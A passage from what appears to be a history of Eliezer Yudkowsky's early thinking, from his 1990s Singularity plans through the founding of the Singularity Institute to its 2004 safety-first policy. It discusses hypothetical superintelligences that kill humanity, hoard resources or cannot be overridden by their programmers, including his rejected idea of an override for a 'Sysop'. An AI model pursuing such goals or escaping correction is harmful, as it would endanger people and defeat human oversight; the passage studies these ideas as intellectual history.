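It opened with the speed-doubling calculation that Hanson later criticised. Papworth quoted the passage in her blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) and said it reminded her of a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. Yudkowsky's calculation gave the year 2021, but he was already treating the date as something he could change, adding, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

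### The Interim Meaning of Life

Two weeks after the announcement, the Extropians were arguing under the subject line "Singularity-worship". A member who posted as Twirlip did not see how Yudkowsky could be so sure of himself, and asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," Twirlip wrote. Yudkowsky replied on 3 December with the reasoning behind his slogan:

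1. People pursue most of their goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. These chains usually end in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied without any justification.
3. A real meaning of life would be a goal that justified itself. It would not depend on anything else, so it would be the same for every mind.
4. Yudkowsky could not work out what it was, but a far more intelligent mind might. Until then, the best goal was to create such a mind.

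He used the same reasoning to predict how superintelligences would behave. He called them "Powers", as Vinge had in his fiction. A Power, he thought, would question all its goals, find out whether human lives had objective meaning, and act accordingly. He concluded that the Powers would be ethical and would not kill people. He also opposed giving them fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because he believed they could backfire badly.

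The argument does not show that a self-justifying goal exists. Yudkowsky answered that if human lives had no objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he did not care whether the Powers ground people up "for spare atoms". On this view the Singularity could not be a bad bet, since it would be worthwhile if there was a meaning to find, and nothing that mattered would be lost if there was not. But most people would say they had a great deal to lose either way. Parents who cannot justify their love for a child to every possible mind still have a reason to keep the child alive.

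Yudkowsky partly noticed a gap in the prediction about ethical Powers. He wrote that it depended on whether the meaning of life could override a mind's built-in goals. A superintelligence like the one Bostrom later imagined, which wanted only park benches, might understand ethics perfectly and still make benches. The prediction also fits badly with the main theme of "Staring into the Singularity", that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible. In another message from the exchange, Yudkowsky quoted a critic's complaint that he was treating many important open questions as closed.

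The four steps alone gave no reason to hurry. If the aim is to discover what matters, reaching the Singularity safely is more important than reaching it early, unless delay is dangerous. By 1998 Yudkowsky was arguing that delay was dangerous, because he expected a devastating war if the Singularity did not come first.

### Carrying on without a promise of survival

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, everyone he loved and the whole human race. He said his dedication would be much the same if the chance of a good outcome were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

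Yudkowsky reasoned that humanity would certainly be dead in a billion years, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He saw no point in leaving that choice to a later generation. He thought humanity might survive the Singularity, and that if it didn't, it would die creating something greater.

Yudkowsky saw this indifference to the odds as a strength, because it let him weigh arguments about the outcome without worrying where they led. He had in fact just retracted a confident claim in front of the people he had made it to. But his indifference also meant that he could hardly be swayed by evidence that the Singularity would kill everyone, which most people would want to matter more than any other evidence. His argument also ignored the time before the choice had to be made. If the choice came a thousand years later, many billions more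 people would live before it, and people would have longer to learn how to make the Singularity go well.

Self-interest is a poor explanation of Yudkowsky's commitment. He had once expected to survive the Singularity and become a Power himself, but he kept working for it after concluding that it might kill him. The argument from the meaning of life explains his commitment only in part. By his own account, he knew what he would do with his life within moments of reading Vinge's sentence, and he set out his arguments over the following years. This suggests that the arguments did more to sustain and direct his commitment than to start it. It does not show that they were bad, since people often see a conclusion before they can defend it.

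### From the stakes to a single purpose

By 2000 Yudkowsky's case depended less on philosophy. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that he was on track to solve "all the problems of the world". He listed child abuse, illiteracy, old age, poverty and tyranny among the evils he was working to end permanently. A much longer document, *The Plan to Singularity*, explained how he meant to do this. Together the two documents argue that the Singularity could solve every other problem and that a small group could bring it sooner or make it more likely, so other goals should rank below it.

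A mind that far exceeded humans at everything might well find disease and poverty easy to solve, but it would also have to want to solve them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that his hope could "never be a promise" and describing futures in which superintelligences had no reason to be fond of humanity. His first step therefore supports a weaker claim, that the Singularity might solve all other problems or might kill everyone. The stakes are just as high, but it is much harder to tell whether hurrying the Singularity is a good idea.

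For the second step he had a general method, which he called "navigation". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed listing the possible futures, giving each a value, and estimating how each action would change their probabilities. The value of an action *A* is the sum, over every future *F*, of the probability of *F* given *A* multiplied by the value of *F*:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*F* | *A*) × V(*F*)

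In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnology war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. The right choice depends on how good or bad these outcomes are, which he did not say. Suppose a Singularity has value *s*, a war has value −*w*, and all other futures have value zero. The first action is then worth 0.50*s* − 0.30*w* and the second is worth 0.45*s* − 0.20*w*, so the second is better if a war is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good.

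Yudkowsky said he had never done such arithmetic, because rough orders of magnitude were enough to give clear advice. He concluded from the method that an effort's importance depends on how much it changes the probability of an outcome, however likely that outcome was to begin with. When the stakes are enormous, a tiny change can outweigh almost anything else. If a successful Singularity would save six billion people, raising its chance by one in a million would save an average of 6,000 lives.

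But lowering the chance by one in a million would do just as much harm. High stakes therefore make it vital to know whether an effort helps or harms, and the method cannot show which it does. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases was that navigation was the wrong tool if small changes in someone's picture of the world would reverse the advice. He did not think the rule applied to building AI quickly, because he expected the alternative to be destruction.

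Yudkowsky believed that a few people could make a difference partly because he thought hardly anyone else was trying. He considered Lenat's program EURISKO the only previous attempt to design an actual mind, and he found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain. Most AI researchers would have disputed that EURISKO was the only attempt. Even if he was right, the lack of other attempts would also mean that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

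His third step affected how he ranked his own wishes. He wanted to create a "Teacher AI" that would give children real, enjoyable mathematics, but he said he wanted this "in my capacity as a human rather than as a Singularitarian". He planned to put it first only as a last resort, if he could not get money for the main work. He felt guilty about spending time on anything except AI, including a programming language he thought the AI would eventually need. This ranking is reasonable if the first two steps hold and additional work does more for the Singularity than it would for anything else.

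In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also thought that someone who expected the Singularity only to end poverty and hunger should divide their efforts in roughly the same way as someone who expected every human to become godlike. He reasoned that once a goal outranks all others, making it more valuable does not change what a person should do. Yet he called the Singularity "a shaping dream" and observed that in practice people's beliefs about it made a large difference to how they acted. By his own account, then, what people imagined affected how committed they were in a way that his reasoning did not justify.

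He wrote that trying to save the world also brought a more immediate reward. He could look any suffering person in the eye, and he lived without the background guilt of a comfortable Western life. "It's a nice feeling," he wrote. The feeling didn't depend on the project succeeding, which may help explain why he kept going.

### What the word "Singularitarian" came to mean

An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. The definition Yudkowsky set out to replace described a person who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a Singularity. He used the word for activists when he opened his closed list in 1999, then made the change explicit in the *Principles*, which defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity".

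Yudkowsky rated activism on a percentage scale. Helping when an opportunity came up counted as 25 per cent, looking for opportunities as 50 per cent, and making plans and creating opportunities as 80 per cent. He admitted that many Singularitarians might currently have nothing to do except wait, but they still qualified if they had the will to act.

Yudkowsky set out nine principles, treating four as part of the definition and five as descriptions of most Singularitarians.

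| Principle | What it asked of a Singularitarian | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | To want greater-than-human intelligence and let the idea shape one's thinking | Definition |
| Activism | To work towards it | Definition |
| Ultratechnology | To use technology and keep religious beliefs out of the engineering | Definition |
| Globalism | To want a Singularity for everyone and share the fate of the majority | Definition |
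| Apotheosis | To hope for endless growth for every human being, while accepting that it might be impossible | Description |
| Solidarity | To treat the Singularity as belonging to all of humanity | Description |
| Intelligence | To put clear thinking above any ideology, including this one | Description |
| Independence | To pursue the Singularity as a personal goal, without needing leaders or permission | Description |
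| Nonsuppression | Not to ban or sabotage other people's technologies | Description |

The Globalism principle excluded anyone who wanted to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind. Yudkowsky called such a person a "posthumanist". Den Otter, whose proposed club would have upgraded its own members, might not have qualified. A selfish person could still join, provided they expected everyone else to receive the same benefits. People who believed that the first group to build AI would control the universe could join too, if they were willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it.

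Yudkowsky explained Independence with a story about three people. Alice has money, Bob has a plan, and Carol has the skills to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol. According to Yudkowsky, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are using one another to pursue the same personal goal. He added that if every other Singularitarian died in an accident, the last one would carry on alone. He warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than other people's.

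Yudkowsky hoped the document would "solidify commitments by solidifying the concept", so he knew that a definition could influence people as well as describe them. His definition also makes the word "Singularitarian" misleading as evidence about whether belief led to commitment. It required commitment, so people who believed in the Singularity but did nothing about it no longer counted as Singularitarians. A study of Singularitarians alone would therefore find that belief and commitment always went together.

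Other people adopted the label "Singularitarian". Worley edited *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a set of answers about the Singularity and the people who called themselves Singularitarians. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for anyone who understood the Singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life, a definition that required no action. Yudkowsky eventually told readers of his website to "forget the word" Singularity because it had acquired too many other meanings.

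### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world. He meant the kind Drexler had described, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He had known about the idea since he was eleven. One danger was "grey goo", an uncontrolled spread of self-copying machines, but he considered a war much more likely. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he predicted that powerful organisations would race to develop military nanotechnology and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, but that nanotechnological weapons had no such limitations.

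Yudkowsky compared deadlines using "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity", the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies came first. His central estimates were 2010 or earlier for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, and 2040 for uploading a human mind. Without intervention, AI would arrive about ten years too late to precede nanotechnology, and uploading about thirty years too late. He therefore set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI, and said that 2005 would be better.

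Yudkowsky believed that AI was relatively easy to speed up with more money and people, but that nobody could bring uploading forward by three decades. He also had little faith in enhanced humans, having said in the 1998 debate that he trusted humans even less than AIs. He expected the first people with improved brains to build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind would be easier than untangling an evolved one.

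Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of slowing down nanotechnology, citing the principle of Nonsuppression. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to terrorists and rogue states, and that politicians who regulated nanotechnology would soon regulate AI as well. Some transhumanists thought AI was the greater danger, and he argued that both sides would lose if each tried to suppress the other's technology. He also doubted his own judgement, since AI hardware might turn out to require nanotechnology.

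Yudkowsky believed that somebody would eventually create a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that humanity could choose only which came first. He preferred a superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. He added that if it were delayed, people already alive would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he didn't want them to die.

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended heavily on when nanotechnology would arrive, which he knew little about. His estimate started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. He moved the date earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He admitted that he had trouble picturing how the disaster would unfold and could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. Preparing for an early deadline was still sensible while the date was uncertain,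 and he allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

Yudkowsky's main reason for haste was that he expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI. He had the order wrong, since AI advanced while Drexler's timetable for nanotechnology failed. Without a race against nanotechnology, he could still point to deaths from old age and the risk of other disasters. But those reasons have to be weighed against the benefits of building the AI more carefully, and in 1999 he gave those benefits little weight.

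Yudkowsky also made plans in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. He wanted survival stations in space to preserve some part of humanity, and he put the species ahead of its individual members, including himself. He proposed designing a crude seed AI in advance, so that someone could run it as soon as nanotechnology produced very powerful computers. As a last resort, volunteers might attach tiny devices to their neurons and hope to become intelligent enough to rescue everyone else. He also considered storing AI research in Australia so that it could survive a nuclear war.

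### What the Plan proposed

On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky noted that he might be able to map the whole path to the Singularity. He had seen a way to get from a new programming language to a program that improved itself. Five weeks later, an Extropian asked whether he had started building his AI. Yudkowsky replied that building it was his life goal, but that he first had to deal with the computer industry. He worried that manufacturers would stop producing the hardware his AI required because ordinary software no longer needed faster chips. So he was designing a language for software that would become more capable with more computing power.

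In the finished Plan, Yudkowsky called this language Flare. It would make complicated programs easier to write, and its popularity would help attract programmers to a harder project called Aicore, a free framework for adding reasoning to ordinary software. Businesses would adopt Aicore to cut their programming costs, and thousands of users would improve it. A new AI industry would then supply the tools, experience and money for Elisson, the seed AI.

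When Elisson seemed ready, the Singularity Institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. Elisson would redesign itself until it far exceeded human intelligence, then use a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to develop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected this to take a couple of days. Tiny machines would spread across the world, disable its nuclear weapons and stop any riots before the Singularity became apparent.

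His timetable was more cautious than this ending suggests. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year of handing the design to another programmer. He expected Aicore to do "something cool" after two or three years and to have many users after about four, which left six years for everything else if the work was to finish by 2010. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

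At this stage Yudkowsky wrote that an artificial mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so his team's task was to start an industry. That made the plan depend on many other people and on a long series of successes. If it had seven essential, independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, all seven would succeed only about one time in five. Yudkowsky called his development times "wild guesses" and admitted that he did not even have a finished design for Flare. He tried to choose early steps that would be useful even if the later ones failed.

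He estimated what the Institute could do with different amounts of money:

| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Nothing | Slow work by at least three part-time volunteers |
| Skeleton institute | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work, nonprofit status and a board |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time programmers |
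| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, conferences and a paid promoter |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Seed AI research, rapid development and mass publicity |

Yudkowsky guessed that the work could begin with about $100,000, as long as $300,000 was available to keep it going for three years. He expected most of the money to come from foundations and wealthy individuals, and hoped the Singularity would become the favourite cause of Silicon Valley's millionaires. He saw little use in membership fees. To find helpers, he planned to write for technology and science fiction magazines, and assumed it would take at least a thousand readers to produce one useful Singularitarian.

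Yudkowsky planned to work on Aicore and sit on the board, but he was "extremely reluctant" to be the Institute's founder. He thought the job needed someone with charisma and a talent for organisation, and he invited suitable readers to contact him. He worried that a board of wealthy donors might lose its nerve when the AI was ready to run, or insist on unworkable rules for it. He wanted the person who understood the AI best to make the design decisions. For the time being he assumed he was that person, though he said one of his lifelong ambitions was to find a replacement.

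Yudkowsky was willing to give his own life to the cause, but he asked for less sacrifice from others. He thought full-time contributors should receive salaries, and wrote that "sacrifice is unnecessary to validate altruism". He disliked the romantic idea that people had to work sixteen hours a day to be worthy of saving the world. In his view, a plan that relied on extraordinary effort would exhaust people and leave nothing in reserve when something went wrong. Because so much was at stake, he concluded that other people should work at a pace they could sustain.

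### From the lists to an institute

Yudkowsky hoped to find these people on the closed Singularitarian list. At the start of the Plan, he told readers who wanted to help make the Singularity happen to consider joining the list. The most promising candidates for the board were scattered across the planet, and he wrote that the cause had begun in cyberspace and had no physical base. He expected the Institute to hold its board meetings over the internet too.

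In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had encountered the same ideas on the same mailing lists. Yudkowsky had time and a plan but no money to start the institute, so the Atkinses provided it. He had hoped for private donors like them because such donors could pay for whatever was most important, while foundations usually tied their grants to particular projects.

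The July 2000 date for the Institute's creation comes from notes that Yudkowsky later added to the Plan. The *Principles* is dated 1 January 2000, but he revised it in April 2001, and its remarks about Friendly AI may come from that revision. He also last changed the Plan in April 2001. In one passage of it he treats 1999 as the present, and in another he describes the state of the world in 2000.

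By then Yudkowsky considered much of the Plan obsolete. The Institute no longer intended to develop its AI as an open-source project, and he thought it might not need to create an AI industry. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which led him to think the work might need fewer resources than he had expected. He kept the old strategy as a fallback.

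This change greatly strengthened the argument for giving everything to the project. In the original Plan, a few people would start something that thousands of others had to finish. Now the same few people might do it all, so each of them mattered far more. The new estimate also suited an organisation that had far less than the $100 million Yudkowsky had associated with reaching the Singularity in time. He may have sincerely believed his technical reasons, but nobody had built any of the three stages, and the new estimate was as untested as the old one.

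Giving up open source also made it harder for the Institute's engineers to leave with the code and start again elsewhere if the board interfered, a safeguard Yudkowsky had wanted. The new Institute aimed to create a seed AI as quickly as possible, but within a year Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that speed should come first.

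## From haste to caution at the Singularity Institute, 2000–2004

The Singularity Institute's founders set it up to build a seed AI quickly. By May 2004, its policy was not to start such a project until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. Yudkowsky still thought the Singularity would decide everyone's future, but he had changed his mind about why a superintelligent machine would behave well.

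Yudkowsky described this change in a series of 2008 essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. He wrote them to teach readers about errors in reasoning, and he could hardly bear to reread his old writing. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". His posts from the time support some of his recollections and contradict others.

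### The belief that intelligence brings morality

As a child, Yudkowsky often heard from his parents that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, for example when he questioned Judaism. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. According to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, when someone later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question as another attempt to play down intelligence. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain a problem about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that a far greater intelligence would have a far better morality.

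He also relied on his argument from the meaning of life, which was supposed to work even if he was wrong about this. In its 1997 version, *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, and the expected value of an action is:

*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so he thought he could ignore it.

Yudkowsky reconstructed this argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and found the gap in it, his assumption that "right" meant "compelling to any mind whatever". If people's wish to live matters without compelling every possible mind, the second term is not zero.

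Nick Bostrom had pointed to much the same gap on the Extropians list in December 1998. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine might recognise what was good without being motivated to do it, and he noted that some very intelligent people were wicked. He wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives that placed a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and argued that programmers could not foresee where a fixed set of values would lead. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead of accepting its programmers' answers. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

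His worry about badly chosen rules was reasonable, and he never gave it up. But programmers would also have to specify correctly how the machine should search for correct answers. The search would help only if such answers existed and the machine acted on them.

Bostrom also argued that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky replied that delay was always harmful, though how harmful depended on the circumstances. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. His reply followed from his view of morality. If the machine would find the right values by itself, its makers could not improve the outcome by taking more care and could only change when it was built.

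By March 2000 Yudkowsky was less confident about the outcome but just as keen on speed. In an argument with den Otter, he called the motives of an advanced AI "a coinflip", since it might be nice or might wipe everyone out. He still wanted to deploy a "Sysop" as soon as anyone could build one. A Sysop was a superintelligence that would manage the solar system much as an operating system manages a computer, and would prevent people from harming one another. He thought that someone would almost certainly have to create one eventually, so waiting only gave other disasters time to happen. He also mentioned the 150,000 people who died every day.

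Rushing at even odds makes sense only if nobody can improve the odds by taking longer. Yudkowsky and den Otter both believed this, because they thought nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. Yudkowsky had considered letting the programmers override the Sysop, but decided that public anxiety about an override would do more harm than not having one. He had also considered an AI that would pause before it became intelligent enough to discover an objective morality, and give uploaded humans about two million subjective years to enjoy themselves. He rejected this because the AI, unsure whether such a morality existed, would reasonably want to upgrade itself and find out.

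These messages contradict one of his later recollections. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that until 2001 he had seen any movement towards superintelligence as a pure good "without a hint of danger", but he had been telling the Extropians since 1998 that it might kill everyone. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 essays, he more plausibly wrote that he had acknowledged the possibility of failure but had not felt it was real, like a teenager who doesn't bother with a seat belt. Nobody can check what he felt, but this would explain how he could put human survival at even odds and still reject an override because it would worry people.

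### A duty to the donor

Yudkowsky traced his change of mind to a small objection that occurred to him in 2000. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realised that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could ignore them on his own premises, because if nothing was right, ignoring them was not wrong. But they would have reason to oppose his project and support one that protected them, and he found the idea of fighting over the intelligence explosion unbearably stupid.

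Yudkowsky also thought about Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and probably wanted to live. He felt that people who helped him out of altruism should not have reason to regret it. He began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality to follow if it found no objective one.

His posts confirm the date and the idea. On 8 September 2000 a member posting as xgl pointed out that Yudkowsky now allowed that there might be no objective ethics. Six days later Yudkowsky replied to Samantha Atkins, who thought his Sysop had serious design problems. He told her that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". He was confident this would work mainly because his own goals had the same structure, which is weak evidence about a machine. He also said he needed to drop other work and write a web page about Friendly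 AI.

In November Yudkowsky told a member called Spike that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI because he had taken objective morality for granted, and that he had got over this. So he was a little too hard on himself in 2008 when he claimed that in 2001 he had still not admitted any important mistake.

None of these posts mentions what Brian Atkins would have wanted, so that part of the story depends on Yudkowsky's memory. If he remembered correctly, he began to study the problem because he felt an obligation to one donor and, as a perfectionist, disliked leaving a hole in his theory. On this account, the size of the stakes did not start his move towards caution, since he had believed for years that everything was at stake and that belief had only made him hurry.

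### *Creating Friendly AI*

The planned web page grew into a document of nearly 280 pages, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Institute published in June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition applied to AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and to AI far more advanced than that. He wrote that success and failure could both have arbitrarily large consequences, and that the future of humanity was at stake.

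He therefore ruled out any safeguard that worked only while the AI had limited intelligence or held false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. The AI would have to be friendly because of its own goals.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to give the AI the aims behind people's moral opinions, so that it could correct those opinions. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there, whatever its programmers believed. This approach still addressed his 1998 worry about programmers' mistakes, but he no longer relied on every intelligent mind becoming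 moral.

He also considered an example used by sceptics, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the story is disturbing because everyone who hears it knows that this is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood what they know, its designers might not have to make any compromises. But Bostrom's objection applies here too, because the AI could fully understand that people would object and still go on calculating. Yudkowsky spent about 150 pages designing goal systems meant to solve this problem.

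Yudkowsky's practical plans changed much less. In the table of contents he put a minus sign beside "regulation" and "relinquishment" (abandoning a technology), and a plus sign beside "selective support". In May 2003 he was still arguing about the role of politics with Bill Hibbard, who thought the Institute neglected it. Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that the Institute still intended to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

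He had reacted to nanotechnology in the same way. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he wrote that when he realised in 1997 or 1998 that it could wipe out humanity, he decided to build AI first, as he had already planned. Both times, he recognised a new danger of extinction but kept his plan and changed only his reasons for it.

Yudkowsky later blamed this partly on treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan. That let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then a 20 per cent chance, and repair his arguments each time without having to reconsider everything at once. But he also credited the plan with making him work full time on the details of AI morality, which was how he eventually found the larger mistake.

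### The realisation of late 2002

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. After he put a draft online, Emil Gilliam asked whether his ideas for AI followed the human mind too closely. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult for human engineers, because they would not understand what they were building.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky changed his mind while trying to write a science fiction story. The story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur, along with each event in the chain leading to it. The effect did not think or evolve. Yudkowsky could now compare it with human intelligence and natural selection. All three pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that did this an "optimization process".

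An AI of this kind needs a way to predict what each action would lead to and a way to rank the results. Yudkowsky's 1999 "navigation" formula had the same two parts, the probability of each future and its value. A more intelligent machine makes better predictions, but nothing in the formula makes its values better as a result. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore steer the world towards any outcome, including a universe full of paperclips.

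He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is presumably because a machine still searching for its final goal has reason to collect whatever would help with any goal, and would go on collecting if there were no goal to find.

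The same stakes now gave Yudkowsky a reason for caution instead of haste. When he thought the outcome did not depend on the programmers' care, he believed they could help only by finishing early. Now he thought that almost any superintelligence would kill everyone unless the programmers gave it the right values, so finishing before they knew how to do that had no benefit. People would still die every day in the meantime, but an unfriendly AI would not save them. Bostrom gave a different argument for putting safety before speed in 2003.

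Yudkowsky's argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee good values, but not that good values are hard to give a machine. For that, he relied on the claim that only a tiny proportion of possible designs would be safe. Someone who accepted the argument but rejected this claim would have much less reason to stop.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the realisation to late 2002 and said that everything "fell into place at once". He compared his old plan to loading a gun, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger, with clever arguments for each step that did not make the risk any smaller. He decided that he should have refused to go ahead until he knew the plan was safe. He would not say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have exaggerated his importance. But he also refused to use the fact that he had never had any code to run as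 an excuse.

A post Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, quoted by a reader called Dynamically Linked in the comments on the essay, makes the break look less complete. In it, he said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, and would give them all his ideas if someone provided at least $100 million a year and found a way round the legal problems with the American drug regulator. Nobody was offering that, he wrote, so the Institute worked on AI, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", a reference to the steady growth of computer power.

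The reader asked whether Yudkowsky had written this before or after his realisation, and the post does not show which. In it he was friendlier to enhancement than in 1998, when he called it "too damn slow", but he still justified working on AI by the lack of money and time for anything else. If he wrote it afterwards, he had realised that he was not ready to build an AI but had not concluded that AI was the wrong thing to work on.

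### A condition for starting

The new rule was official by the spring of 2004. In the first issue of the Institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, announced a policy on any project with "a major potential for existential risk" (Emerson, 2004). The Institute would not begin one "until it has been proven" that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. Emerson also reported that the Institute's theory of AI was close to completion but that its theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work.

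This policy of making safety a condition for starting would have blocked every AI project that Yudkowsky had planned since 1996. But the Institute still wanted to hurry. In the same bulletin, it advised that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and it presented work on Friendly AI as the way to protect the Singularity's integrity. It was also starting to assemble a development team because it considered itself close enough to being ready.

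Proof was a very demanding standard. Alex U, a reader of the 2008 essay, objected that similar reasoning could delay any powerful technology, even the water wheel, until someone proved it completely safe. Unlike a failed water wheel, a failed superintelligence could kill everyone, which is a reason to demand much stronger evidence for it than for other inventions. But that doesn't show that anyone could ever meet a standard of proof.

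A proof would also need an exact statement of what counted as good for humanity. Yudkowsky proposed one in 2004 in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B. Yudkowsky argued that an AI should similarly work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act on those wishes where they agree.

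Yudkowsky intended this to keep the programmers from imposing their moral mistakes on everyone forever, and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who programmed the AI. The first concern goes back to his 1998 argument with Bostrom and the second to his worries in 2000 about the project. He still wanted a machine to find better moral answers than its makers had, but it would now look for them in what humans cared about, because he no longer expected to find a morality that would bind every mind.

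The document described an aim but did not explain how a machine could compute it. People's improved wishes might also disagree too much to give the AI any guidance. The proposal did not make the term "Friendly AI" clear to everyone, either. Four years later, Tim Tyler, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, asked "Friendly - to whom?" and complained that hundreds of blog posts had discussed the term without explaining it.

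### What caution cost him and what it left alone

Yudkowsky thought the change had lowered his standing among people who wanted to build human-level AI. They respected people who had code or were ready to write it once they had funding. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost status. Yudkowsky believed this attitude had helped keep him from stopping sooner, because he shared it.

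Some replies to the essay bear him out. One commenter called his approach "batty as hell" and compared him to a man who spends his life thinking about the Great American Novel before writing it. But Ben Goertzel, who ran his own AI project, said that what Yudkowsky was doing was commonly called "theoretical AI research" and that many academics did it. The loss of status may therefore have been limited to the few people trying to build such a machine outside the universities.

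Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a more serious criticism. He expected that solving the problem of Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could see what the problem required until they had put their rivals and "the ticking clock" out of their mind. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that getting somewhere faster was pointless without knowing that it was a good place to be.

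These are good reasons not to build a dangerous AI oneself. But the Institute's rule applied only to the Institute, and Legg's point was that these reasons do not help if somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky did not give up his belief in an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) stated that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from one. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the main question as how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, which Hanson had pressed him on in 1998. Yudkowsky acknowledged that very little formal work existed on Good's thesis, although it had by then guided his own work for some seventeen years.

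The change also strengthened his sense that a few people had to act. In his first plans, it mattered little who reached superintelligence, because almost any group that did so would do good. After 2002 he thought that nearly any such group would kill everyone, and that the world needed the rare people who understood why. He wrote that even being the best available project was not enough, because nature did not grade "on a curve".

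### From a private rule to a worldwide halt

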